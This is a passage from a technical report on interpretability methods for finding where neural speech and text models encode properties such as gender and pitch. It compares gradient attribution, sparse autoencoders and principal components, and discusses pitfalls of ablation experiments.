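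Oskin then repeated the search from random starting points. When both searches succeeded, the two sets had an average overlap of 0.31 (the number of components in both sets divided by the number in either). That is far above chance, but in a fifth of cases the sets shared no components. These figures do not apply directly to a protected speech model, because each set preserves one prediction at one position, while the speech model has to work for every frame and speaker.

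Probe results suggest that speech models have similar redundancy. Chowdhury and colleagues could predict gender from small random sets of coordinates almost as well as from selected ones. Sivalingam and Thayasivam (2025) found small sets of WavLM's coordinates that were enough to classify sounds as voiced, fricative or nasal. Both studies tested what a classifier could predict from the coordinates, not which coordinates the model needs for its own computation.

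The property and cluster lists are different selections of neurons to keep, and each preserved some speaker information in the one-shot tests. Lin, Cheng and colleagues do not report how many neurons the lists share. If the overlap is large, the shared neurons would be a good set to test alone. If it is small, neither list can contain all the neurons that carry speaker information.

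## Gradient attribution and learned features: other ways to locate a property

Both lists in the pruning experiments came from activation counts, which don't measure a neuron's effect on the model's output. Researchers working on text models developed a method that works back from the output to measure how much each neuron contributes to a particular answer. Others look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many units, instead of single neurons.

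### Scoring neurons by their effect on an answer

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons in BERT that express facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They gave the model a sentence with the answer left blank. Let $P(a_i)$ be the probability of the correct word when neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ at the blank, and let $\bar a_i$ be its normal activation there. The neuron's score is

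$$\mathrm{Attr}_i=\bar a_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar a_i)}{\partial a_i}\,d\alpha$$

The gradient inside the integral measures how much the probability changes when the activation changes slightly. The method averages this gradient as the activation rises from zero to its normal value, then multiplies by that value. This is a form of integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017.

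Suppose the probability is $P(a)=1/(1+e^{2-2a})$, where $a$ is the neuron's activation, which is normally 3. The probability is 0.12 at $a=0$ and 0.98 at $a=3$. The gradient at 3 is only 0.035 because the probability has almost stopped rising. Multiplying this single gradient by the activation gives 0.11, which badly understates the neuron's effect. The gradients at activations of 1, 2 and 3 are 0.50, 0.21 and 0.035, and their average times 3 is 0.75. With 20 steps, the number Dai and colleagues used, the estimate is 0.85, and the exact integral is 0.86.

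For any smooth curve, the exact value is $P(3)-P(0)$, the drop in probability from zeroing the neuron, so the formula describes a single-neuron ablation. Gradients are useful because one backward pass computes them for every neuron at once.

Taken literally, though, the formula needs a separate series of steps for each neuron. BERT has 36,864 feedforward neurons, so with 20 steps and nine prompts, each fact would require 6.6 million gradient calculations. Dai and colleagues report an average of 13.3 seconds per fact, so they presumably scaled many neurons together. The scores would then add up to the effect of zeroing the whole group, and a neuron's score might not equal the effect of removing it alone.

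### Knowledge neurons

A neuron can score highly because it helps with grammar or with a particular word in the prompt. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues phrased each fact in several ways, using about nine templates per relation. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored more than 20 percent of the highest score. Of these, they kept only the neurons that more than 70 percent of the prompts shared, and adjusted this percentage until each relation averaged two to five neurons per fact. Because they tuned the procedure to produce this range, the small number of "knowledge neurons" is not a discovery about BERT.

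They compared these neurons with a baseline that used each neuron's activation as its score and was otherwise the same.

| Measure | Chosen by gradients | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability after zeroing | −29.03% | −1.47% |
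| Change in the correct answer's probability after doubling | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Average activation on web text mentioning both parts of the fact | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Average activation on random text | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The changes are relative, so zeroing the neurons would lower a probability of 0.50 to about 0.35. BERT would often still give the right answer. The zeroing result is also partly circular, since the method selects neurons whose removal should lower this probability. The web text is better evidence because the researchers did not use it to select the neurons.

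They also tested whether removing one relation's neurons affected other relations. For each of four relations, they zeroed the value vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often across its facts. For places of birth, this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the missing words, by 106.6 percent on that relation and 1.1 percent on other relations. For work locations, the increases were 141.2 and 10.1 percent.

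The baseline is weaker than the activation counts used on speech models because it selects neurons that are very active whatever the text, whereas Lin and colleagues exclude neurons that several groups share. The comparison therefore does not show that gradients would find better gender neurons.

### Targets and constantly active neurons

Gradient attribution requires a model output. A text model already assigns a probability to "Dublin", but HuBERT has no output for "female", so researchers would first have to train a classifier on top of it. The scores would then depend on the classifier as well as on HuBERT. A classifier for gender and one for speaker identity could also produce different lists of neurons from the same recordings. Counting activations doesn't require a classifier.

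Starting from zero creates another problem. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for every voice, and the classifier fails without it. It will score highly for "female" on women's recordings and for "male" on men's, although its activation does not distinguish them. Filtering across prompts makes this worse, because it keeps the neurons that matter across all of them. Starting from the neuron's activation on a contrasting recording would solve the problem, because the activation would be the same on both recordings and the score would be zero.

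In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small and found such neurons. Eight neurons each scored in the top 20 on at least 16 of 20 prompts with unrelated answers. Three of the eight were active on 79 to 88 percent of ordinary text. Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the correct answer's probability by an average of 8 percentage points. Balogh concludes that these neurons route information that other parts of the model supply.

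That rise is hard to reconcile with the formula, since removing a neuron with a positive score should lower the probability. The neurons may interact when removed together, or the ranking may have differed from the original one. In BERT, facts with different relations shared almost no neurons, which suggests that the problem is not universal.

### Do knowledge neurons contain knowledge?

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that these neurons hold patterns of word use that are too superficial to count as knowledge. They applied the same method to grammar, using 1,000 sentence pairs that differ in a word such as "those" or "that" before a noun.

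Grammatical number was as easy to localize in BERT as factual knowledge. Gradient attribution identified one neuron for 93 percent of word pairs with "this" and 75 percent of those with "that", and another for every pair with "these" or "those". Zeroing the second neuron lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "several", and raised that of most singular ones.

It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually comes before plural nouns but is not grammatically plural, since one can write "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together. They also found that suppressing the selected neurons changed at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices between the right and wrong forms.

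Their other tests used ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing feedforward weights. After they edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for a "toothache", it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After they changed Canada's capital to Rome, the model did not complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada".

The test with "scattered" provides the most direct evidence in the study. The small number of overturned choices could mean that other neurons carry the same information, which would be evidence against storage in a few neurons but not against knowledge. The failed edits show that ROME changes a narrow association, but a better edit to the same layer might generalize. Speech researchers can adapt the "scattered" test by checking whether "female" neurons respond to women with deep voices. If the neurons do not respond, they may only track pitch.

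Dai and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply, but later studies bear on the dispute. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether different phrasings of a fact lead to the same neurons by calculating the share of each fact's neurons that appeared for more than one phrasing. In LLaMA3-8B, 77 percent of facts fell below their consistency threshold with all three attribution methods. Even the facts above the threshold had an average share of only 0.16 with Dai and colleagues' method.

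Erasing the neurons for one phrasing affected other phrasings much less for inconsistent facts (a score of 0.04) than for consistent ones (0.30). Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons found for inconsistent facts are specific to the question rather than to the fact. The original filter makes this variation hard to see because it discards neurons that only a few phrasings share.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, 2026) provide evidence for more abstract neurons. They looked for neurons that were consistently and unusually active at a name across prompts with different questions about it. In the text model Qwen2.5-7B, the same neuron ranked first for most spellings and phrasings of "Barack Obama", with similar results for acronyms and for names in several languages.

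Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced the model's normalized recall of facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. This is a stronger intervention than zeroing because it reverses the neuron's effect instead of only removing it. Of 200 such neurons, 131 passed the researchers' test for selective forgetting. Results were weaker in the other six models. The neurons seem to identify who a question is about, not just a surface pattern, but the facts could be stored elsewhere.

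### A score from a single forward pass

Running many gradient steps is expensive in large models. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, proposed a score that needs only the activations from one ordinary run. If $x$ is the vector before the neuron adds its contribution $a_i v_i$, the score for the correct word $w$ is

$$\mathrm{Imp}_i=\log p(w\mid x+a_i v_i)-\log p(w\mid x)$$

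The method gets each probability by multiplying the vector directly by the model's output matrix, as though there were no later layers. A neuron's importance depends on how much it raises the answer's score relative to the other words' scores. Suppose the vocabulary has four words, whose scores before the neuron's contribution are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the fourth word is the answer. Its probability is 0.64. If the neuron adds 1, 1, 1 and 3 to the scores, that probability rises to 0.93 and the neuron's importance is about 0.37. If it adds 3 to all four, the probabilities do not change and its importance is zero.

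The researchers compared eight such rules by zeroing the top ten neurons for each question. These are the average probabilities of the correct answer for four of the rules:

| Rule for choosing ten neurons | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Size of activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |
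| Length of value vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |

Removing the most active neurons slightly raised the probability, which fits the poor results for raw activation in the emotion experiments.

The score misses neurons that affect the output only through later layers. For example, a neuron in layer 3 may matter only because it activates one in layer 20. Yu and Ananiadou look for these "query neurons" separately, by checking how well a neuron's contribution matches the key of an important later neuron. In this report's notation, neuron $j$ adds roughly $a_j\,(v_j\cdot k_i)$ to the pre-activation of neuron $i$. For a speech encoder, a trained classifier would have to replace the output matrix.

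### Circuits of about 200 neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons a model needs for a whole behaviour. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Each example pairs two sentence openings, such as "The parents" and "The parent". The measure $m$ is how much higher the model scores the correct verb form than the incorrect one.

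They ranked the neurons by attribution on 300 pairs and took the top $k$ as the circuit $C$. On 40 new pairs, they then held units at their average activation. Let $m(S)$ be the result when only the units in $S$ vary normally, with $A$ standing for all units. The two metrics are

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(A)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(A\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(A)-m(\varnothing)}$$

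Suppose the full model has a difference of 4 and the model with every unit held at its average has a difference of 0. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the other units alone give 0.4, its completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so despite its name, a lower completeness score is better. Faithfulness corresponds to protected pruning without retraining, and completeness corresponds to ablation.

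Earlier comparisons had favored features from sparse autoencoders over neurons. Arora and colleagues made two changes to the method. They measured neurons inside the feedforward layer instead of the coordinates of its output, which made circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which treats normalization factors, attention weights and part of each nonlinearity as constants when calculating gradients. The resulting function is linear, so its gradient is constant and RelP needs only one backward pass, where integrated gradients used ten.

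With both changes, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect scores, and neuron circuits were about as small as those made of autoencoder features. The abstract gives the size as roughly $10^2$. The study counts a neuron separately at each word position, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower.

Paired examples also address the problem of constantly active neurons, because the score uses the difference between a neuron's activations on the two sentences. The circuits were still small when the researchers ranked neurons without pairs, using zero as the baseline. For gender in speech, a comparable pair would be a recording and the same recording converted by software to a voice of another gender.

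The result does not show that 200 neurons can handle agreement alone, because holding the others at their averages preserves whatever they contribute to every sentence. Other small sets of neurons might also work equally well. Agreement is a simple choice between two verb forms, and it was tested here on four sentence templates.

A second experiment used a question that takes more steps. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model must get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The tracing found 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups. For five of the six groups, multiplying the group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, so the result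 shows only that some neurons have an interpretable role.

### Superposition

Even a good ranking of neurons can fail if the model does not use one neuron per property. A layer can represent more properties than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each property, which researchers call superposition.

Suppose a layer has four neurons and represents each property by activating two of them. There are six possible pairs, so the layer can represent six properties. A deep voice might activate neurons 1 and 2, a breathy voice 1 and 3, and background music 1 and 4. If only one property is present, the active pair identifies it. But if one property activates neurons 1 and 2 while another activates 3 and 4, all four neurons are on, and other combinations of properties would produce the same pattern. Superposition therefore works best when few properties are present at once.

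No neuron in this layer is active for only one property. Neuron 1 is active for deep voices, breathy voices and music, so an activation count that subtracts shared neurons could discard it. Zeroing it would weaken all three properties without fully removing any. The deep voice lies along the direction $(1,1,0,0)$, so detecting it requires reading neurons 1 and 2 together.

A property can also lie along a mixed direction without superposition, especially in a layer's output, where little in training pushes pitch to align with any one coordinate. Arora and colleagues suggest this is why their circuits were much smaller inside the layer than at its output, since the nonlinearity inside is applied to each neuron separately.

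A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the separate properties. It expands a vector into a larger set of features, only a few of which can be active at once, and learns to rebuild the original vector from them. In the four-neuron layer, an ideal autoencoder would learn six features, one for each pair of neurons.

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that such features clearly outperformed neurons in two Gemma-2 text models. Removing the features most active for a fact reduced the correct answer's probability by about 85 percent, 1.9 times the reduction from removing knowledge neurons. A language model also predicted activations from descriptions much more accurately for features than for neurons.

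This comparison gives features one advantage, since the best ones came from the vector after the feedforward layer, which also includes everything the residual connection carried past it. Features that the autoencoder learned from the feedforward activations did slightly worse but still beat neurons. Removing one of these features can also alter many neurons at once, so removing equal numbers of features and neurons is not an equal change. Arora and colleagues compared circuit sizes on a different task and with a newer attribution method, so the two results do not contradict each other.

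### Sparse autoencoders on speech

*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of HuBERT and the speech recognition model Whisper. More than half of the learned features were consistent across random seeds. Some responded to specific sounds such as laughter or whispering. Adjusting features reduced Whisper's false detections of speech by 70 percent with little effect on its word error rate, so at least some features affect what the model does.

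Erasing a concept required removing 19 to 27 percent of the features. That is a large share for a method meant to isolate concepts in a few units, though Aparin and colleagues present it as effective separation.

*Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* (Guta, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder that, unlike an ordinary one, is designed to separate speakers from words. It has 5,120 features, of which 256 are active in each frame. Each feature belongs to either a linguistic or a paralinguistic route. One version assigns the features to routes in advance, with 240 linguistic and 16 paralinguistic features active per frame.

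The autoencoder is trained to produce linguistic features that can be used to recognize phones, and paralinguistic features that can be used to predict speaker, emotion, pitch and loudness. Additional classifiers are trained to predict each kind of information from the features meant for the other kind, and the autoencoder is trained to make them fail. WavLM stays frozen. The researchers then trained new probes on each set of features, so the results do not depend on the classifiers used in training.

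| Features from WavLM Large | Phone error, LibriSpeech | Speaker accuracy, LibriSpeech | Phone error, MSP-Podcast | Speaker accuracy, MSP-Podcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder, all features | 6.84% | 100.0% | 30.86% | 60.79% |
| Linguistic route | 10.68% | 0.8% | 31.45% | 18.62% |
| Paralinguistic route | 94.81% | 99.6% | 79.00% | 69.38% |

The separation is nearly complete on LibriSpeech, since random guessing among its 251 speakers would be right 0.4 percent of the time. It is less complete on MSP-Podcast, where the speaker can still be identified from the linguistic route in almost a fifth of recordings. Loudness is also still easy to predict from that route, with a correlation of 0.80.

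Guta and colleagues also swapped features between recordings, using a second speech model called SPEAR. Replacing one recording's paralinguistic features with another's preserved 99.57 percent of the phones, and a classifier identified the second speaker in 98 percent of cases. Swapping the linguistic features instead replaced 94.26 percent of the phones and kept the original speaker in 96 percent of cases. These swaps show a double dissociation between linguistic and paralinguistic features without deleting any.

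However, the training created much of this separation. Without the opposing classifiers, a probe could identify the speaker from SPEAR's linguistic route 99.8 percent of the time, compared with 6.2 percent for the full method. The routed autoencoder also had more than twice the ordinary autoencoder's error in rebuilding WavLM's vectors. The study therefore shows that nearly separate codes for words and voices can be built from these vectors, but not that WavLM itself keeps words and voices in separate units or uses them separately, because the exchanged features went to classifiers and not back into WavLM.

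### Directions for pitch and gender

Principal component analysis is a simpler way to find directions. It finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. It needs labels only for naming the directions it finds.

Janse van Rensburg and colleagues used it to find the WavLM directions described earlier, the first of which tracks pitch and gender. They averaged the vectors over each recording, which removes most of the variation between individual sounds, and calculated 50 directions from LibriSpeech. The second direction matched loudness and speaking rate, the fourth matched the second formant (one of the resonances that distinguish vowels), and the eleventh matched the balance of high and low frequencies.

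To resynthesize speech with a changed voice, they shifted every frame $x$ of a recording along direction $v$:

$$x'=x+\alpha\sigma v$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of recordings along that direction and $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. Moving along the second direction changed the average loudness of the resynthesized speech from 40 to 70 decibels. Pitch stopped changing after a shift of about four standard deviations along the first direction.

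The gender result comes from correlations measured on 100 hand-picked recordings of only ten speakers, five of them women, so one unusual voice could shift it. The method also cannot separate pitch from gender when the two vary together, and lists of gender neurons have the same problem.

A follow-up, *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces* (Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper, 2026), split WavLM's vectors into a part that changes over time and a part that stays constant for each speaker. Pitch and gender again dominated the first direction of the constant part, but pitch also appeared in a later direction of the changing part. The model plausibly represents how deep a voice is separately from how its pitch rises and falls. This fits the HuBERT probes, in which pitch in hertz became harder to read in the middle layers while pitch relative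 to the speaker's median did not.

Directions can also be used to find neurons. Apart from normalization, neuron $i$ moves its layer's output along a direction $d$ by $a_i\,(v_i\cdot d)$. Ranking neurons by this product for the pitch direction would show which ones push the output toward a higher or lower voice, and ablation could then test them.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in what they require. Activation counts and probes need labelled speech, and gradients need both labelled speech and an output to explain. Autoencoders and principal components can find directions without labels, but someone must then interpret them. The table describes the evidence each method gives by itself and what it would take to show that the model uses the units. None of the methods can establish that a property lies only in the chosen units.

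| Method | Labels needed | Main cost | Unit found | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation counts | A group for each frame or recording, and sometimes phones | One forward pass per recording | Single neurons | Presence; use requires ablation |
| Probes | A value of the property for each frame or recording | One forward pass per recording, then training a classifier | A layer, or a weighted set of units | Presence; use requires an intervention |
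| Integrated gradients | The correct output for each input | Repeated forward and backward passes | Neurons that affect that output | Estimated use; ablation can confirm it |
| Single-pass attribution | The correct output for each input | One forward pass and a calculation per neuron | Neurons that affect the output directly | Estimated direct use; ablation can confirm it |
| Sparse autoencoders | None for basic training; labels to name or route features | Training another network | Learned directions | Presence; use requires changing features inside the model |
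| Principal components | None to find directions; labels to name them | One forward pass per recording and a matrix calculation | Directions at right angles | Presence; use requires shifting vectors inside the model |

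## What an ablation result can hide: replacement values, general damage and redundant neurons

The drop in accuracy after an ablation depends on the values that replace the neurons' outputs, and it can come from damage unrelated to the property. Accuracy may also stay the same even if the neurons carry the property, because the rest of the model can make up for their loss. Most research on these problems concerns text models, and speech researchers have adopted only some of the resulting checks.

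### What to put in a neuron's place

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, but other replacement values are possible. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a reference set of inputs. Resampling uses its activation on another, randomly chosen input. Patching uses its activation on an input that researchers choose for a purpose, such as a recording of a man reading the sentence that a woman read in the original.

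If a neuron has activation $a$ and value vector $v$, changing the activation to $\tilde a$ changes the layer's output by $(\tilde a-a)\,v$. With $\bar a$ as the average activation, the change from zeroing splits into two parts:

$$-a\,v=-\bar a\,v-(a-\bar a)\,v$$

The part $-\bar a\,v$ is the same for every input and removes an offset, much like deleting a bias from the layer. Only $(a-\bar a)\,v$ depends on the input, so only this part can carry information about the input. Mean ablation removes it and leaves the offset in place.

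Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.6 for every female voice and 2.4 for every male voice, and its value vector is $(3,-1)$.

| Replacement | Change in output, female voice | Change in output, male voice |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (−7.8, 2.6) | (−7.2, 2.4) |
| Mean (2.5) | (−0.3, 0.1) | (0.3, −0.1) |
| Value from the same gender | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Value from the other gender | (−0.6, 0.2) | (0.6, −0.2) |

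Zeroing moves the female output 26 times as far as mean ablation does, and it moves the male output almost as far in the same direction. If the activation were 2.5 for every voice, the neuron would carry no information, but zeroing it would still move every output by $(-7.5,2.5)$. Later layers were trained with that offset present, so the model could easily make mistakes without it.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary replacement value because nothing makes it a neutral state for a component. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing an irrelevant component can also push later, relevant ones into states they do not normally reach. That study had to keep more components to preserve performance when it set the rest to zero instead of to their averages. *Optimal ablation for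 interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposed using whichever constant keeps the model's loss lowest.

Mean ablation and resampling also have problems. If a neuron's activation is 5 for women and 0 for men, its average of 2.5 may never occur in real speech. Resampling uses values that do occur, but a single draw is noisy, so researchers need many. In speech, they would also have to match frames by sound, because replacing a frame of [ah] with a frame of [s] changes information about the sound as well as the speaker. The replacement should come from another speaker's [ah].

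How much the offset matters for speech depends on how the neurons are selected. The subtraction step of Lin and colleagues gives some protection, because a neuron with a large, constant activation would be in the top 1 percent for both women and men and would be removed from both lists. The margin used to select emotion neurons gives less protection, because it can select a neuron whose gate is positive for 90 percent of tokens in angry speech and 80 percent in all other speech, and such a neuron may have a large offset. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman only zeroed or amplified their neurons, and amplification also enlarges the offset.

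### Twelve neurons that passed a random control

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found a clear case of a removed offset in Qwen3-0.6B, a small text model. The model answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two lettered options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz measured the margin by which the model scored the correct letter above the wrong one.

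The study selected twelve neurons from two layers, six because they had the largest effects on the margin when zeroed alone and six using a gradient-based estimate. Zeroing all twelve at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, cut the margin by 27 percent. Zeroing twelve random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The chosen neurons had similar effects on reworded questions and cut the margin by 24 percent on ten new ones. By the standards of many neuron studies, this would be a successful localization.

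Yavuz then replaced the twelve activations with their values from other capital questions. The margin changed by about 1 percent at most, even when the other question had a different correct letter. Mean ablation also had almost no effect. The activations were nearly constant, typically differing from their average by 0.12, against a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing had removed an offset that the answer depended on, and there was no sign that it had removed information about Paris or which letter was correct.

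Because the replacement values came from questions of the same kind, the test cannot detect information that all these questions share. For example, the neurons might indicate that the next word should be a letter, a signal that would vary across ordinary text but not across these questions.

Removing offsets can even produce a double dissociation. Suppose a classifier answers "female" whenever a score is above zero, and one neuron adds 2 to the score of every voice. Removing that neuron makes the classifier answer "male" for every woman who scored below 2, and causes no mistakes on men. If another neuron subtracts 2 from every score, removing it causes mistakes only on men. Neither neuron responds to the speaker's gender, and mean ablation would reveal this because replacing each neuron's output with its average would leave every score unchanged.

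### How much of a group is necessary?

In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" The model has to get from the film to Simba and then to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and kept those that each of three small models answered correctly by a sufficient margin.

For each question, the study picked twelve neurons and patched them with their activations from the first step alone, which is to identify the film's main character. The answer "flips" if the model then scores Simba above Scar. Twelve neurons have only $2^{12}=4{,}096$ subsets, so Yavuz could test every subset. In the last three rows of the table, a value above 1 means the margin is below zero.

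| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers flipped by the twelve neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Answers flipped by twelve random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer, median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
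| Share of margin lost, patching from the question's own first step | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Share lost, patching from a different two-step question | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Share lost when the same neurons are patched on other questions | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Unlike the neurons in the capital experiment, these neurons were sensitive to values from other questions, and they mattered much more for their own question than for others. But patching in values from an unrelated question also removed most of the margin, so some of the effect came from disrupting "Scar" and did not require information about Simba.

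Ablating the full group was rarely necessary to change the model's answer, and often ablating either of two separate parts was enough. Whether such separate parts exist depends partly on how close the model was to changing its answer. Suppose each of the twelve neurons lowers the margin by 1 when ablated. If the margin starts at 3.5, ablating any four neurons flips the answer, and the twelve contain three separate sets of four. If it starts at 6.5, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven share at least two.

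The results fit this pattern. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. However, Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing the results for one model.

This is a pilot-scale study. The largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, no model has more than eleven questions, and each question has only one random control set. The selection also favors neurons that matter individually, so it could miss groups that work only in combination. Researchers can't test every subset of a list of gender neurons because the lists are far too long, but they could ablate random halves of a list. If each half does nearly as much damage as the whole, the damage doesn't depend on any one group of neurons in the list.

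### When a few neurons break the whole model

Ablation can also remove neurons that a model needs for everything. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes a search for such neurons in 21 text models. Qin, Yu and colleagues added random noise to the input and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They zeroed neurons from the top of the ranking until perplexity rose at least tenfold, which took 3 to 45 neurons. In Qwen2.5-72B, zeroing three raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 22,000 and reduced accuracy to zero on all seven benchmarks.

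Most of these critical neurons appear to be coordinates of the feedforward layer's output, not hidden units. Removing hidden units did less damage, but zeroing the ten highest-ranked hidden units still raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B from 17.9 to 73.6, a large general effect for ten neurons.

Severe damage also required zeroing all the critical neurons together. In Llama-3.2-1B, which had four, perplexity was at most 18.5 after zeroing any one, 19.7 after any two and 24.9 after any three, but about 1.6 million after zeroing all four. Testing these neurons one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered much.

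Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a wider range of controls in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*. They looked for neurons that were strongly active on four prompts covering general knowledge, mathematics, code and a language other than English. Their "keystone neurons" include channels in both the attention and feedforward layers. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

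| Intervention | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| None | 71.3% |
| Zero 90 keystone neurons | 0% |
| Zero as many random neurons within one type of module | 70.2–71.8% |
| Zero as many neurons with large weights | 67.6% |
| Zero a random 1% of all neurons | 49.7% |
| Zero a random 10% of all neurons | 0% |
| Replace keystone activations with their average on a prompt | 0% |
| Replace each keystone neuron with a random one from the same layer and module | 0% |

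The number of neurons removed (90), their module type or the size of their weights therefore does not alone explain the collapse. The weight control is less convincing in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where removing neurons with large weights lowered MMLU accuracy from 75.7 to 45.2 percent, so large weights may explain part of the effect in that model.

Ji and colleagues describe the result as a loss of all capabilities, which is too strong for some models. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell to zero on every benchmark, but perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. MMLU has four options per question, so a score of zero is lower than guessing would give and suggests that the model stopped giving answers in a readable form.

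Mean ablation was as destructive as zeroing here, whereas it was harmless in Yavuz's first experiment. The keystone neurons' activations vary little relative to their average, but a 5 percent variation in an activation of 100 is still 5, which may be more than most neurons ever contribute. Mean ablation therefore removes the offset problem but can still cause general damage.

A random control is unlikely to reveal this kind of damage. Suppose a speech model has four critical neurons that cause a collapse only when all four are missing, and a selector picks all four. If its list contains 0.5 percent of the model's neurons, a random set of the same size has about a one in 1.6 billion chance ($0.005^4$) of containing them all. Ablating the list would cause a collapse that random sets almost never cause, and researchers could mistake it for a list of gender neurons.

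Testing other groups and other tasks can reveal general damage, as the cross-effects in Audio Flamingo 3 did for emotion neurons. For gender neurons, phone recognition would be a useful test, since a model should be able to recognize a vowel without knowing who said it. Lin and colleagues report only speaker identification results after erasing gender, so the erasure may also have damaged other tasks.

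### When later layers make up for the loss

A small drop in accuracy does not show that the removed neurons were unimportant, because other parts of the network may compensate for them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer in a language model often increased a later attention layer's effect on the answer.

They compared a layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is the change in the answer's score when the layer is ablated but every other layer keeps its original output. The total effect, which an ordinary ablation measures, also includes the effect of the resulting changes in later layers' outputs.

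Suppose a layer adds 5 to the score of the correct answer, a later attention layer adds 1, and a later feedforward layer subtracts 2. When researchers remove the first layer, the attention layer adds 3 instead, and the feedforward layer subtracts only 0.5. The direct effect of the removal is a loss of 5, but the total effect is a loss of only 1.5, because the changes in the later layers offset 3.5 of the 5 points, or 70 percent.

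This is close to the amount McGrath and colleagues observed at middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, across 1,209 factual prompts. They used resampling, which replaced the original activations with activations from 15 other prompts, and the results varied considerably between replacements. Their model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training, so a model can compensate for ablated parts without having been trained with units disabled.

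The compensation has two sources. First, when one attention layer is ablated, another partly takes over, which is redundancy. Second, late feedforward layers normally lower the score of the most likely word, and they lower it less when the ablation has already reduced that score. This second effect makes an ablation look less harmful even if no other component carries the missing information.

Adjacent layers can hide a neuron's contribution in a similar way. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven language model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added some of the missing content, especially early in the network.

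The reversal occurs only along some directions. Patrawala and colleagues estimated how strongly a layer responds to a small change along different directions. A response of −1 cancels the change completely, while a positive response reinforces it. Many of the strongest directions in the previous layer's contribution had responses near −1, and others were around 0.5.

Suppose a neuron adds 2 along a direction where the next layer's response is −1 per unit. The next layer adds −2, so the total is 0. If researchers zero the neuron, the next layer adds 0, and the total is still 0. The ablation has no visible effect beyond the next layer, although the neuron was active and the next layer responded to it.

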